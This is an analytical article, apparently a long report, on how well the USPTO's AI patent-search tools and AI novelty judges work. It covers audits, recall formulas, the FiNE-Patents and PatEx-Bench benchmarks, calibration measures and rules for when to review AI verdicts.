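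The only detailed complaint comes from an anonymous attorney who commented on IPWatchdog. The attorney's client had joined in the hope of avoiding one or two office actions. Of the ten documents they received, the attorney considered three "at best tangentially relevant" and the other seven useless, too different in structure to support a rejection. This is one person's account of one application, and even if it is accurate, it doesn't show whether the tool failed. The tool may have missed much closer documents, or there may have been none to find, in which case even a perfect search would have returned ten poor matches. Neither the attorney nor the office could tell which from the list without another search.

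The plan for evaluating the pilot would not have resolved this. In its notice, the USPTO said it would study how early results affected applicants' behavior and whether it could produce the lists on a larger scale, and that it might collect data on how useful applicants found them. None of this would involve looking for documents that the lists left out. The office also promised to follow GAO's leading practices for pilots where applicable. That would be an improvement, since GAO had found that seven of the 14 earlier USPTO pilots it examined did not evaluate outcomes in a way that could inform decisions about expanding them.

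### What $71.5 million bought

The inspector general's auditors had already found the same gap in the tools that examiners use. By July 2024 the USPTO had spent about $71.5 million on AI patent search, or about $8,000 per examiner. In 2019 planning documents, the office said the project would suggest additional prior art to examiners and prepare for a search that applicants could see before examination. It never made the first goal measurable. The office tracked how many examiners used the tools but not whether their searches became better or broader, and its dashboards had no targets.

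One official told the auditors that the USPTO had broadly defined success as getting the tools released. Officials also said that the director at the time had ordered the search tool and that both AI projects in the audit had short deadlines. The developers did not consult examiners before building the search tool. The office said it chose its similarity models because they dealt with "issues of breadth and depth", but it had no measure of either. The auditors concluded that the office could not say whether the tool was providing its intended benefit.

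The auditors did not test the tools or find that they searched badly. The tools could be excellent even though the office had failed to measure how well they worked. The office told the auditors that it had begun collecting evidence on whether the tools made searches more comprehensive and reduced rework. Usage figures can't replace that evidence, because people use tools for many reasons, including that their managers expect it.

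The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General also sent a survey to 8,805 examiners and supervisors in August 2024. Among respondents who had used the tools, 40% were satisfied with More Like This Document and 36% with Similarity Search. Some of the others may have been neutral rather than dissatisfied. Only 1,822 people (about 21%) replied, and the office warned that the results did not represent all examiners. People with complaints may have been more eager to answer.

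The USPTO's own survey covers a representative sample of more than 700 examiners, so its results should generalize better. GAO reported that 46% of them were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied with their prior art search tools in early 2024. That figure covers all search tools, including non-AI tools that crashed, a problem examiners in GAO's focus groups complained about at length. In comments on the previous year's surveys, examiners said the available AI tools prolonged their work and were not yet useful.

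User satisfaction is a poor guide to recall, because users notice irrelevant results and slow software but not a document that never appears. An examiner could prefer a tool that quickly returns ten plausible patents but misses the one that matters over a tool that includes it in a long, messy list.

In its March 2025 reply, the USPTO agreed with all five of the auditors' recommendations, including that it set clear and measurable objectives for the search tools. It also defended its record, describing its AI practices as among the most robust in the federal government, pointing to thousands of active users and saying that it now placed examiners on the teams developing the tools. It said that it had always had metrics for the search tools, focused on how examiners used them in deciding on patents. For its separate classification tool, the office had explored directly comparing the AI's output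 with that of human contractors. A similar comparison for search would have addressed much of the auditors' criticism.

### The office's case

There is still a good argument for using the tools before anyone has measured how well they work. An examiner can read and discard an irrelevant suggestion in a few minutes, and a relevant one can prevent an invalid patent that might last 20 years. If examiners search as carefully as before and then look at the tool's suggestions, the result should rarely be worse.

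Examiners also need help with searching. They spend about 40% of their time on it, and in most of GAO's focus groups they said they often lacked time to search thoroughly. The number of US patents grew from just under 9 million at the start of 2015 to more than 12 million in 2024. A computer can compare an application with all of them, which no person can do.

USPTO director John Squires told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that the office had made its AI search tools mandatory for every application in July 2025 and added three enhanced versions of Similarity Search in February 2026 (Squires, 2026, *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*). He also said AI had contributed to examiners putting foreign prior art on record more often. This is the most relevant evidence the office has offered, because American examiners search foreign patents less regularly than American ones. A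 tool that searches both at once could help them find foreign prior art they would all tend to miss.

The testimony did not include a figure for the increase, however, and a document on record may not have changed a decision. Examiners might cite more foreign patents because the tool makes them easier to find, while still basing their rejections on the same American patents. A count of the rejections that depended on a foreign document found only by the AI tool would be more informative. The office could look for this in its files if examiners recorded which search produced each document.

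Making the tools mandatory also removed the easiest way to measure their effect. While their use was optional, the USPTO could have randomly assigned applications to be searched with or without them, then had other examiners look for what each group of searches missed. Now that every application gets an AI search, usage figures are not evidence of quality, and a comparison of results from before and after July 2025 would not separate the tools' effect from everything else that changed. The office could still run an experiment by temporarily exempting a random sample of applications. It could also withhold the AI results until the examiner had finished a first search, then record what the AI results added.

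### How much a machine adds to an examiner

That last experiment would measure the quantity that matters. Let *h* be the chance that examiners find a defeating document by their own efforts, if there is one. Let *k* be the chance that, when they have missed it, the tool lists a defeating document and they recognize it. Then the chance that the examiner and the tool together find one is

r = h + (1 − h)k

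A tool with high recall can still have a low *k*. If it finds 70% of defeating documents but the examiner would have found the same ones, *k* is zero and the second search adds nothing. A tool that finds only 30% can be valuable if examiners usually miss those documents.

There is also a danger that examiners will search less once they have the tool. The following figures are illustrative and assume that half of all patent claims have a defeating document:

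| Examiner's own search (*h*) | Tool's contribution (*k*) | Combined *r* | Chance that "nothing found" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 23% |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 18% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 20% |

If examiners keep searching as before, even a modest tool makes a search that finds nothing more trustworthy. If they cut back so that *h* falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the tool needs a *k* of 0.4 to make such a search as trustworthy as it was before. *k* would probably rise somewhat as examiners did less, because they would begin to miss easy documents that the tool can find. The office would still need to measure both *h* and *k* to know whether these searches had become more or less trustworthy.

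*k* depends on the reader as well as the machine. Michel's searcher retrieved the 2014 clipper application but left it out of the report. A list of only ten documents would have made the application harder to overlook, but someone would still have had to see why it mattered.

### When the wording misleads the tool

A similarity tool depends on text that the applicant wrote, and applicants have reasons to coin their own terms for familiar parts or to describe an invention so that it may sound unlike earlier ones. Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal (2020), in *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities*, studied how this kind of incomplete input affects machine-assisted searches. They combined an analysis of patent examination data with an experiment in which some people searched for prior art with a machine-learning tool and others with a traditional keyword tool.

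The machine-learning tool was biased toward documents whose text resembled the patent claims, and people needed knowledge of the field to find the most relevant prior art. Someone who knows the field can recognize an ordinary component under an unusual name and search for what it does, while someone who doesn't has little reason to doubt a list of documents that all sound like the application. In the study, skill with the tool itself also mattered.

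Language models have become much better at matching different descriptions of the same thing since that experiment, so its estimates should not be applied directly to the tools that the USPTO released in 2026. But applicants still have the same incentive. Once they know that a machine will search with their text, they can try several versions on a similar tool and file the one that brings up the least prior art. The office could test whether this works against current tools by having experts rewrite applications in misleading terms and checking whether the same documents still appear.

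The experiment also suggests that searches work best when they combine examiners' knowledge with the tools' ability to search widely. This supports the office's policy of keeping examiners in charge, but it makes assigning them applications from unfamiliar fields look riskier. Many examiners told GAO they receive such applications, and they are less able to notice when the applicant's wording has led the tool to search the wrong area.

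### Relying too much on the list

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people online to research and compare products, and randomly gave them either a conventional search engine or a search tool built on a large language model, which answers questions in ordinary prose. People with the AI tool finished faster and used fewer queries. When the tool's information was reliable, their decisions were about as accurate as those of the other group. When the tool made errors, they tended to rely on the wrong information.

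In a second experiment, the researchers colored parts of the AI's answers to warn of possible mistakes. This helped participants notice the errors and make better decisions, with little effect on most other measures. Unlike shoppers, patent examiners have technical training and a duty to look further. But they also work under severe time pressure, so they would be tempted to accept a faster way of reaching a plausible answer.

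This remedy works less well for prior art search, because a warning color can mark a doubtful sentence on the screen but not a document the tool failed to find. The closest equivalent would be a warning about the whole search, for example that the tool has often missed prior art in this field or that the most important documents may not be patents. To give such a warning honestly, the office would first need to measure how often the tool misses prior art in each field.

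### From search tools to AI agents

The USPTO has been more cautious with generative AI, which can write text as well as retrieve it. Its officials said in an April 2026 webinar that examiners could not yet use generative AI for official examination, although in the summer of 2025 the office had given supervisors an approved tool to try. *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout* (2026), an account of the webinar by the law firm Snell & Wilmer, describes plans for small pilots over the following year. Examiners would design the pilots, which would use AI to interpret patent claims, summarize inventions and match each part of a claim to a passage in an earlier document.

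Barry Schindler, then deputy commissioner for patents, promised no expansion without clear evidence of better quality. The office planned to measure time saved on routine work, the clarity of first office actions, examiners' satisfaction and changes in how often applicants continue to argue after a final rejection. This is better than counting a tool's release as success, but a tool could do well on all four measures while missing more prior art. For instance, applicants argue less when examiners grant their patents, so fewer disputes could mean that examiners are writing better rejections or that they are rejecting too few applications.

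Stakeholders described four conditions as non-negotiable: examiners must remain the authors and final decision-makers, the tool must run in a secure environment, its workings must be explainable and auditable, and every suggestion must be traceable to a source. Traceability is an excellent safeguard when the tool points to a document, because the examiner can open it and check whether the passage is there, but it protects much less when the tool finds nothing. In that case, the best available trace is a record of the collections and queries the tool tried, which is what Michel's search firm provided.

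*USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (Graham, 2026) reports that in October Schindler, by then acting commissioner, predicted that AI agents could cut the time for a review to a year, since examiners could "pick up the phone and have conversations." Agents are systems that carry out a series of steps with less direction from the user. In February, the average time from filing to a final outcome had been 27.9 months. Schindler's prediction concerns only speed, but quality could also rise if agents took over routine work and left examiners more time to search and talk to applicants.

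Speed matters to the USPTO because of its backlog, and it argues that delay is expensive for inventors. It estimates that an American company gains an average of about $35,000 for each week cut from the wait. GAO's *Patent Backlog Reduction Efforts Pose Risks to Examiner Retention and Examination Quality* reviewed the campaign to reduce the backlog in November 2026. The number of applications awaiting a first decision had fallen from about 838,000 in January 2025 to about 756,000 in August 2026, but the average wait for a final decision had grown by 11%. Squires had told Congress to expect longer waits for a time because examiners were working through the oldest cases first.

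GAO lists three measures behind the campaign: the office expanded its use of AI search tools, required examiners to review more applications, and cut their training. Because the office did all three at once, the smaller backlog is not evidence that AI made examiners faster. GAO expects the office to miss its target of fewer than 599,000 applications until at least 2031 unless fewer examiners leave. Attrition rose from 2.9% in fiscal year 2020 to 7.6% in 2025. The examiners' union, former officials, and others warned GAO that the heavier workload could keep it high. Examiners and others also told GAO that the changes could make examination worse.

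Higher quotas and less training together make an empty search riskier to rely on. Examiners have less time for their own searches and are less able to recognize when the tool is wrong. In the formula, higher quotas lower *h*, and less training can lower both *h* and *k*. The AI tools may be good enough to make up the difference, and they have probably improved since the auditors' 2024 survey. To find out, the office would have to pay someone to search again on applications where both the examiner and the tool found nothing.

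## Judging novelty with the earlier document in hand: the FiNE-Patents test and calibration

An examiner who has found a promising document still has to decide whether it discloses the whole invention. AI systems can judge this too. A skeptical reader can check the verdict by reading the same document, even if the system finds the patent claim novel over it.

In *Is It Novel and Why?*, Knappich, Hätty and colleagues (2026) built FiNE-Patents, a benchmark for judging novelty with the earlier document in hand. It leaves out the search for documents. *Novel or Not?* (2026) tests AI agents on that search.

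### One patent claim, feature by feature

FiNE-Patents contains 3,658 first patent claims from 3,163 applications to the European Patent Office, mostly in computing and telecommunications. When the office's examiners object that a claim lacks novelty, they often note in a written opinion which paragraphs of the earlier document disclose each piece of the claim. Knappich and colleagues used an AI model to extract these notes.

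Half of the patent claims in the benchmark are original claims that the examiner rejected over the earlier document, and these are labelled "not novel". The other half are amended claims that the office granted, and these are labelled "novel" over the same document. The system receives a claim and the full text of the earlier document, which averages about 11,700 words. It has to find the relevant passages, identify any new features and give a verdict.

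As an example of features, Knappich and colleagues describe a method for sorting texts into categories. Suppose that the closest earlier document describes an imaginary program for organizing e-mail:

| Feature of the patent claim | What the earlier document describes | Disclosed? |
|---|---|---|
| Converting text into tokens (words or parts of words) | The program splits each e-mail into words | Yes |
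| Applying a neural network to the tokens | A neural network turns the words into a list of numbers | Yes |
| Matching the resulting numbers to a set of categories | The program groups e-mails with similar numbers, without any set categories | No |

The one missing feature is enough to make the patent claim novel over this document, although the claim may still be obvious. But if a paragraph near the end mentions that the program can also label each e-mail as "spam" or "not spam", the document discloses all three features. A system that overlooks that paragraph will give the wrong verdict, even if it is right about everything else.

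Real documents are often less clear. In *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?*, Ikoma and Mitamura (2025) ran an earlier test on US applications, giving models the paragraphs that examiners had cited. One patent claim covered a memory system that creates parity, extra data used to detect or repair errors. The cited paragraphs never mention parity, but they describe moving data into a register, and Ikoma and Mitamura consider parity implied. The model called the claim novel, which counted as a mistake. Someone who had read only those paragraphs might well have agreed with the model. Examiners can also look at the drawings and the rest of the document.

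### Scoring well without reading the evidence

The most accurate system on FiNE-Patents did not use the earlier documents. Knappich and colleagues trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, only on the text of patent claims and their labels. It gave the right verdict on 75.2% of the 1,844 claims in the test set. Novelty depends on what the earlier document contains, but this classifier would give the same verdict whichever document an examiner had found.

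The classifier had learned shortcuts, patterns that tend to accompany the right answer in a dataset without being the reason for it. Here they come from how applicants respond to rejections. Applicants usually add features to get around the earlier document, so granted patent claims are longer. Knappich and colleagues removed this clue by sampling equal numbers of novel and non-novel patent claims at each length. They also deleted the reference numbers that link a patent claim to its drawings, because granted patent claims averaged 12.1 of them and the original versions only 0.3.

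Subtler traces of the changes remained. To identify them, the researchers trained a simpler model whose workings they could inspect. It relied partly on words that lawyers use to narrow a patent claim, such as "wherein" and "characterized", and on the technical field and the punctuation.

The nail clipper that an examiner rejected over part of a gun shows how this could go wrong. If the applicants had added "wherein the trigger releases a blade", the word "wherein" would have pushed such a classifier toward "novel". That verdict would be correct if no blade appears in the gun patent. But the classifier would have given the same verdict if the earlier document had described an identical nail clipper.

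To detect this behavior in other systems, Knappich and colleagues selected 278 patent claims from the test set that BERT had got wrong. BERT therefore scores 0% on this subset, while random guessing would score about 50%. Another system that relies on the same shortcuts should also do badly.

| System | Sees the earlier document? | Correct, full test | Correct, subset built to defeat shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
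| BERT, trained on patent claims | No | 75.2% | 0% |
| Simpler trained model | No | 66.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | No | 53.7% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | Yes | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Yes | 69.1% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, combining several attempts | Yes | 70.7% | 67.5% |

The best language-model setup scored 70.7% overall and 67.5% on the subset. The subset is so small that its score has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points, so the drop could be due to chance. Such a small drop is good evidence that the model wasn't relying much on BERT's shortcuts, though it could have had others of its own. Removing the document is a more direct test. Without it, the smaller Qwen model's accuracy fell from 61.4% to 53.7%, so most of its modest advantage over guessing came from reading the document. BERT had the highest overall accuracy, so an office that chose a system on that measure alone would have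 picked it.

In Ikoma and Mitamura's test, the models did worse when they were also given the earlier text. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right up to 72.9% of the time when it saw only the patent claim, but at best 58.0% when it also saw the paragraphs the examiner had cited. Shortcuts such as claim length may explain much of the higher score. Ikoma and Mitamura balanced claim lengths in their training data but not in their test set, and in the unbalanced data novel claims averaged 216 words while the others averaged 112. One of the two researchers tried 20 cases and got 13 right from the claims alone and 12 right with the cited text. Twenty cases are too few to show a difference, but the results suggest that the task is difficult for a person with the same limited material.

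In *PatRe*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write office actions for 480 US patents. GPT-5-mini matched the examiner's decision 51.4% of the time with no earlier documents and 50.0% with the references the examiner had considered. Developers therefore can't assume that a model uses the right evidence just because they supplied it.

These scores probably understate what AI can now do. Ikoma and Mitamura's models are several generations old, and Knappich and colleagues tested only models that a patent office could run on its own computers, because unpublished applications are confidential. But stronger models could be better at finding shortcuts, so testers should still run them with the earlier document removed or replaced with a different one.

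### Did examining each feature help?

Knappich and colleagues tested whether AI systems do better when they work through a patent claim feature by feature, as examiners do. They compared a single pass over the claim and document with a procedure that examined each feature separately and then asked the model for an overall verdict. The feature-by-feature procedure used more than seven times as much input text. F1 in this table is a score out of 100 that combines the share of the model's selections that were right with the share of the right material that it selected.

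| | Qwen3-30B, single pass | Qwen3-30B, by feature | Qwen3.5-397B, single pass | Qwen3.5-397B, by feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying new features (F1) | 38.6 | 53.7 | 44.7 | 59.7 |
| Finding passages for each feature (F1) | 14.7 | 14.9 | 19.2 | 20.9 |
| Patent claims it called novel | 69.1% | 88.5% | 50.8% | 30.2% |
| Correct verdicts | 61.4% | 57.9% | 69.1% | 63.3% |

Both models became much better at identifying the new features but worse at the final verdict, possibly because small errors add up. Suppose a document discloses all six features of a patent claim, and the model recognizes each one 95% of the time, independently. It will recognize all six only about 74% of the time (0.95<sup>6</sup>), and the rest of the time it will wrongly call the claim novel. This fits the smaller model, which called 88.5% of the patent claims novel. But the larger model had the opposite tendency,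 so such errors can't be the whole explanation.

Giving the smaller model the passages that examiners had cited didn't help either. It got 61.6% of the verdicts right, about the same as in a single pass over the full document. The difficulty seems to be judging what the passages disclose.

The breakdown can still help an examiner, who can look for the one feature the model marked as new instead of rechecking the whole patent claim. The breakdown would also expose some mistakes that can't be seen from the verdict alone. In one of Ikoma and Mitamura's cases, a model did not identify a "speculative instruction prefix" in the earlier document as an example of the "latent modification instruction" in the patent claim. Its verdict of "novel" was still correct, presumably because the amended patent claim had other new features.

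### Measuring calibration

A model that is right 70% of the time may be almost certain to be right in some cases and guessing in others. Someone deciding whether to check a particular verdict would like to know which kind of case it is. The model can state its confidence, but this helps only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right when it states that level of confidence.

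Researchers measure calibration by grouping verdicts by stated confidence and comparing the average confidence in each group with the share that turned out to be right. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, did this for an OpenAI model's predictions about its own success. In August 2026, the model listed unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers then had it try. After they removed problems that were faulty or already solved, 87 remained:

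| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 (0%) |

To turn such a table into one number, researchers take the gap between confidence and success in each group, weight it by the size of the group and add up the results. This is the expected calibration error:

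expected calibration error = Σ (n<sub>b</sub> / N) × |average confidence in group b − share right in group b|

Here *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of cases in group *b* and *N* is the total. For the 87 problems the error is 0.513, or about 51 percentage points. The model's average estimated chance of success was 61.7%, and it solved 10.3% of the problems.

The model's stated chances were still useful for ranking the problems. It solved 4 of the 17 problems that it had given a 75% or higher chance, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the stated chances to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

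This was a hard test because the model chose problems by its own estimate of success, so it was more likely to choose ones it had overrated. Predicting success on an unsolved problem also differs from judging a document, so the same gap might not appear in patent work.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly reports 25% confidence would be expected to score 0.1875, and lower is better. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it isn't a pure measure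 of calibration, but the wide spread suggests that users should test the particular model they plan to rely on.

A system can be well calibrated without using the evidence. BERT was never given an earlier document, yet if it had assigned 75% confidence to every verdict on FiNE-Patents, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated on the full test set. On the 278 patent claims chosen to expose its shortcuts, it would have assigned the same 75% and been wrong every time.

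### What is known about confidence on patents

FiNE-Patents scores verdicts without probabilities, so the best available evidence on calibration comes from related tasks. *PEDANTIC* (Knappich, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) tested two older Qwen models on whether patent claims were clear enough to satisfy US law. The models were usually very confident one way or the other, but their confidence had no clear relationship to their accuracy. However, the more confident a model was in an individual objection, the more likely the examiner was to have raised a similar one, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.51. This is another argument for asking models for their reasons as well as a verdict.

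Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks in Patent Understanding*, gave models pairs of very similar patents and asked whether they were the same. Two of the larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini, were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. The wording of the question also affected the answers, and one small model tended to answer "yes" whether it was asked if two patents were the same or if they were different. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.92 between high confidence and accuracy, so its evidence on confidence is mixed.

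In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), an AI judge and a patent attorney scored the same draft patents. The AI's scores for the quality of the drawings rose and fell with the attorney's but were consistently too high. Its scores for the strength of the patent claims were about right on average but hardly tracked which drafts the attorney preferred. A user could correct the drawing scores by subtracting a few points, but no such adjustment would fix the claim scores.

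These studies used different models and tasks, and none shows how closely a current model's confidence in its novelty verdicts would match its accuracy. A patent office would have to measure that itself. According to *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), when AI judges are overconfident, people must either trust every verdict or review them all.

### When to accept a verdict unchecked

If the confidence is calibrated, a simple rule can tell users which verdicts to review. Let *c* be the confidence, *E* the cost of an error and *K* the cost of a check. Accepting the verdict has an expected cost of (1 − *c*)*E*, because the verdict is wrong with probability 1 − *c*. A check costs *K* whether or not it finds an error. So it's cheaper to accept the verdict unchecked when

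(1 − c) × E < K

Suppose an error costs $40,000 and a check costs $2,000. Then 1 − *c* must be below 2,000/40,000, or 5%, so the user should accept only verdicts with more than 95% confidence. At 90%, the expected cost of accepting is $4,000, twice the price of a check.

The two verdicts can have different thresholds. If a wrong "not novel" costs only $10,000, perhaps because the applicant can read the document and object, the threshold for that verdict is 80%. A wrong "novel" may go unchallenged for years.

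The rule also assumes that a check always shows whether a verdict is right. If the checker catches only half of the errors, a check prevents half as much loss for the same price, and the threshold falls from 95% to 90%. An unreliable checker is worth consulting on fewer verdicts, although the verdicts left unchecked are no safer than before.

### How a change in base rates breaks the rule

By design, FiNE-Patents contains equal numbers of novel and non-novel patent claims. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time on both kinds. Among 1,000 claims, 500 of them novel, it correctly calls 350 novel and wrongly calls another 150 novel, so 350 of its 500 "novel" verdicts, or 70%, are right.

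Now suppose that only 200 of the thousand are novel. The judge correctly calls 140 of these novel but also wrongly calls 240 of the other 800 novel. Its "novel" verdicts are now right 140 times out of 380, or 37%. In general, if *b* is the share of patent claims that are novel, *s* the judge's accuracy on those and *t* its accuracy on the rest, the chance that a "novel" verdict is right is

sb / (sb + (1 − t)(1 − b))

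The earlier formula for an empty search assumed that examiners never mistake a harmless document for a defeating one. This version allows for both that mistake and the reverse.

| Accuracy on novel / non-novel patent claims | Share that are novel | "Novel" verdicts that are right | "Not novel" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 70% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 70% / 70% | 20% | 37% | 90% |
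| 96% / 96% | 50% | 96% | 96% |
| 96% / 96% | 20% | 86% | 99% |
| 92% / 33% | 50% | 58% | 80% |
| 92% / 33% | 20% | 26% | 94% |

A judge that is right 96% of the time and reports 96% confidence passes the 95% threshold. But if only a fifth of the patent claims are novel, accepting one of its "novel" verdicts has an expected cost of about $5,700, so the user should pay the $2,000 for a check. The judge is still right 96% of the time overall, but its "novel" verdicts have become less reliable and its "not novel" verdicts more reliable. A calibration test that combined the two would not reveal this change.

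The last two rows use Llama 3 70B's accuracy in Ikoma and Mitamura's test when the prompt included the cited paragraphs and two worked examples. The model was strongly biased toward answering "novel". Ikoma and Mitamura closely read a sample of 20 of its verdicts and found six mistakes, all failures to recognize that the earlier document disclosed the invention.

Base rates can easily change within a patent office. Claims are often too broad at the first examination and are more likely to be novel after applicants have narrowed them. A search tool that always returns ten documents will return many that disclose only part of the invention. If an office calibrates a judge at one of these stages, the judge's confidence could be misleading at another.

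If the judge's accuracy on each kind of patent claim stays the same, an office can correct for the new base rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring both accuracies on cases that people have also judged. In the example with 70% accuracy, the judge calls 38% of patent claims novel. Working backward gives the true share:

(0.38 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.20

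The office can put this 20% into the formula above and get the right 37%, but only if it has test cases of both kinds. In *QuantumNovelty* (2026), for example, an AI panel rejected all 14 granted patents, partly because of a software fault, and after repairs it allowed five of nine. This suggests that the panel was too strict, but the sample included no bad patents, so nobody can tell how well the panel would have caught them.

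The judge's accuracy may also change along with the base rate. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) adjusted AI judges' confidence on one kind of task and then applied the adjustment to another. A common method made the probabilities worse in 34% of cases, and adding a correction for the new base rate raised this to 49%. A simple adjustment based on just 16 labeled examples from the new task made them worse in 9%. Most of the judges were small models, but Afrin and Shihab also prove that, for a model of any size, no method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels from it or an assumption about what has changed.

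### Controlling errors without trusting the confidence

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that works even if the AI's confidence is badly calibrated and the base rate keeps changing. An expert reviews every verdict below a confidence threshold and a random sample of those above it. The procedure then adjusts the threshold according to the errors the expert finds.

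Suppose the user wants no more than about 10% of the AI's errors to escape review, and has the expert check 5% of the verdicts above the threshold. With a step size of 0.01, each error the expert finds in this sample raises the threshold by 0.17, because it probably represents many others that nobody checked. Each error the expert finds below the threshold lowers it by 0.001. If the AI becomes overconfident, the expert finds more errors in the sample, so the threshold rises and the expert reviews more verdicts.

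The mathematical guarantee needs a lot of data. With these settings, the expected share of errors that escape differs from 10% by at most 120 divided by the expected number of errors, so the user needs about 2,400 expected errors to guarantee a gap of at most 5 percentage points. The procedure may do better in practice. It limits the share of errors that escape, not the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. It also assumes that the expert always discovers the truth, which is more plausible if the expert has the earlier document in hand than if they are repeating a search.

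### Whose answers count as right?

All of these methods need reference labels, and a system calibrated to examiners' often conflicting decisions predicts what examiners would decide, including their mistakes.

In the earlier example of a thousand patent claims, 150 of the 650 that examiners granted were bad. Suppose a system predicts "grant" with 95% confidence for a set of claims, and examiners do grant 95% of them. The system is perfectly calibrated to the examiners' decisions. But if these grants are wrong as often as grants in general, only about 73% of the claims are sound. If an error costs $40,000, accepting one of these verdicts has an expected cost of almost $11,000, instead of the $2,000 implied by the stated confidence.

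The labels in FiNE-Patents are probably better than this, because they concern a single document and at least three examiners share responsibility for each European decision. But the "not novel" labels come from an examiner's first opinion, and an applicant may have changed the patent claim to avoid an argument even if that opinion was wrong. Knappich and colleagues suggest investigating how reliable the opinions are and how often experts would agree on the same cases. The experts would have to read the earlier documents without knowing what the examiner had decided.

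## Searching a million patents: the PatEx-Bench test

The systems tested on FiNE-Patents received the earlier document along with the patent claim. A system that took over part of an examiner's search would have to find that document first. *Novel or Not?* describes PatEx-Bench, a benchmark published in October 2026 that tests both the search and the decision that follows. It contains 1,000 US patent applications. For each one, an AI agent searches a collection of about 1.01 million patents and 52,000 scientific papers, decides whether to reject the application, and writes an office action.

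The best agents agreed with the examiners' decisions almost nine times out of ten, but used less than a third of the documents the examiners had cited.

### From query to decision

Each agent is a language model running inside a harness, the software that carries out the model's requests and returns the results. The agents have three ways to search. A Boolean search returns every document that meets a condition, such as containing "nail" and "clipper" but not "hammer". BM25, an older method, ranks documents higher if they share many of the query's words, especially rare ones. BGE-M3 is a similarity search, like the USPTO's AI tools. The agent reads the list of results, opens the documents that look promising, and then either searches again or writes its decision. It can take at most 50 steps.

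The benchmark measures recall at three points. Let *C* be the set of documents that the examiner cited, and let *D* be the set that the agent's searches returned, that it opened, or that it used in its decision. In each case

recall = |C ∩ D| / |C|

Suppose the examiner cited four documents. The agent's searches return 80 documents, including two of the four. It opens ten, including one of those two, and relies on that one in its office action. Its recall is 50% for documents returned, 25% for documents opened and 25% for documents used. The other 78 results have no effect on these scores, even if one of them is better than anything the examiner found.

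These are the results for five of the 13 models:

| Model | Decisions matching the examiner's | Cited documents returned | Opened | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.0% | 48.7% | 35.6% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 85.6% | 41.4% | 30.1% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.9% | 44.1% | 26.8% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 87.6% | 35.5% | 21.8% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.7% | 23.2% | 12.1% | 12.0% |

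Qwen3.6-27B had the highest decision accuracy, although it used only 19.5% of the cited documents. Its lead over Claude Opus 5 was six applications in a thousand, which could easily be chance. The two models differed much more in the share of cited documents they used.

Claude Opus 5 missed documents mostly at the search stage. Of every 100 documents that examiners cited, about 51 never appeared in its search results. Another 13 appeared but the agent did not open them, and it opened 3 more without using them.

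### Found but never opened

*Novel or Not?* describes one AI patent application for which the agent's search returned the document the examiner had relied on. The agent never opened the document and wrote its office action without it. The office action gave some of the correct legal grounds for rejection and no wrong ones, so someone who graded only the grounds would have seen an incomplete but otherwise sound answer.

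In a second case, the agent split the patent claim into separate ideas and reworded its queries for each search tool. It opened the candidates to check them and worked out what each one contributed to the argument. It kept the examiner's document throughout and got both the decision and the legal ground right.

Michel's search firm made a similar mistake with the 2014 clipper application, but nobody could find out whether the searcher had looked at it. The agent's record shows whether it looked at the document, but not why it passed it over. The agent may have treated the title as irrelevant, or what it already had as enough.

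### What a program that always rejects would score

An agent can often get the decision right without finding anything, because most first decisions on US applications are rejections. Examiners initially rejected 86.4% of applications filed between 1996 and 2005 and allowed 11.4% outright, according to Patent Trademark Blog's *What is the utility patent probability of success?* A program that rejected everything would have matched about 88% of those decisions, slightly more than any agent did on PatEx-Bench.

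The published results don't include this rule as a baseline. Its score would depend on the share of rejections among the benchmark's own thousand applications, and that share varies a lot with the kind of decision:

| Decisions to predict | Correct if the program always rejects |
|---|---|
| First decisions, applications filed 1996–2005 | 88% |
| First decisions in a fast-track program, 2024 | 67% |
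| All office actions in 480 recent examinations | 55% |
| Final outcomes, 1996 to mid-2013 | At most 44% |

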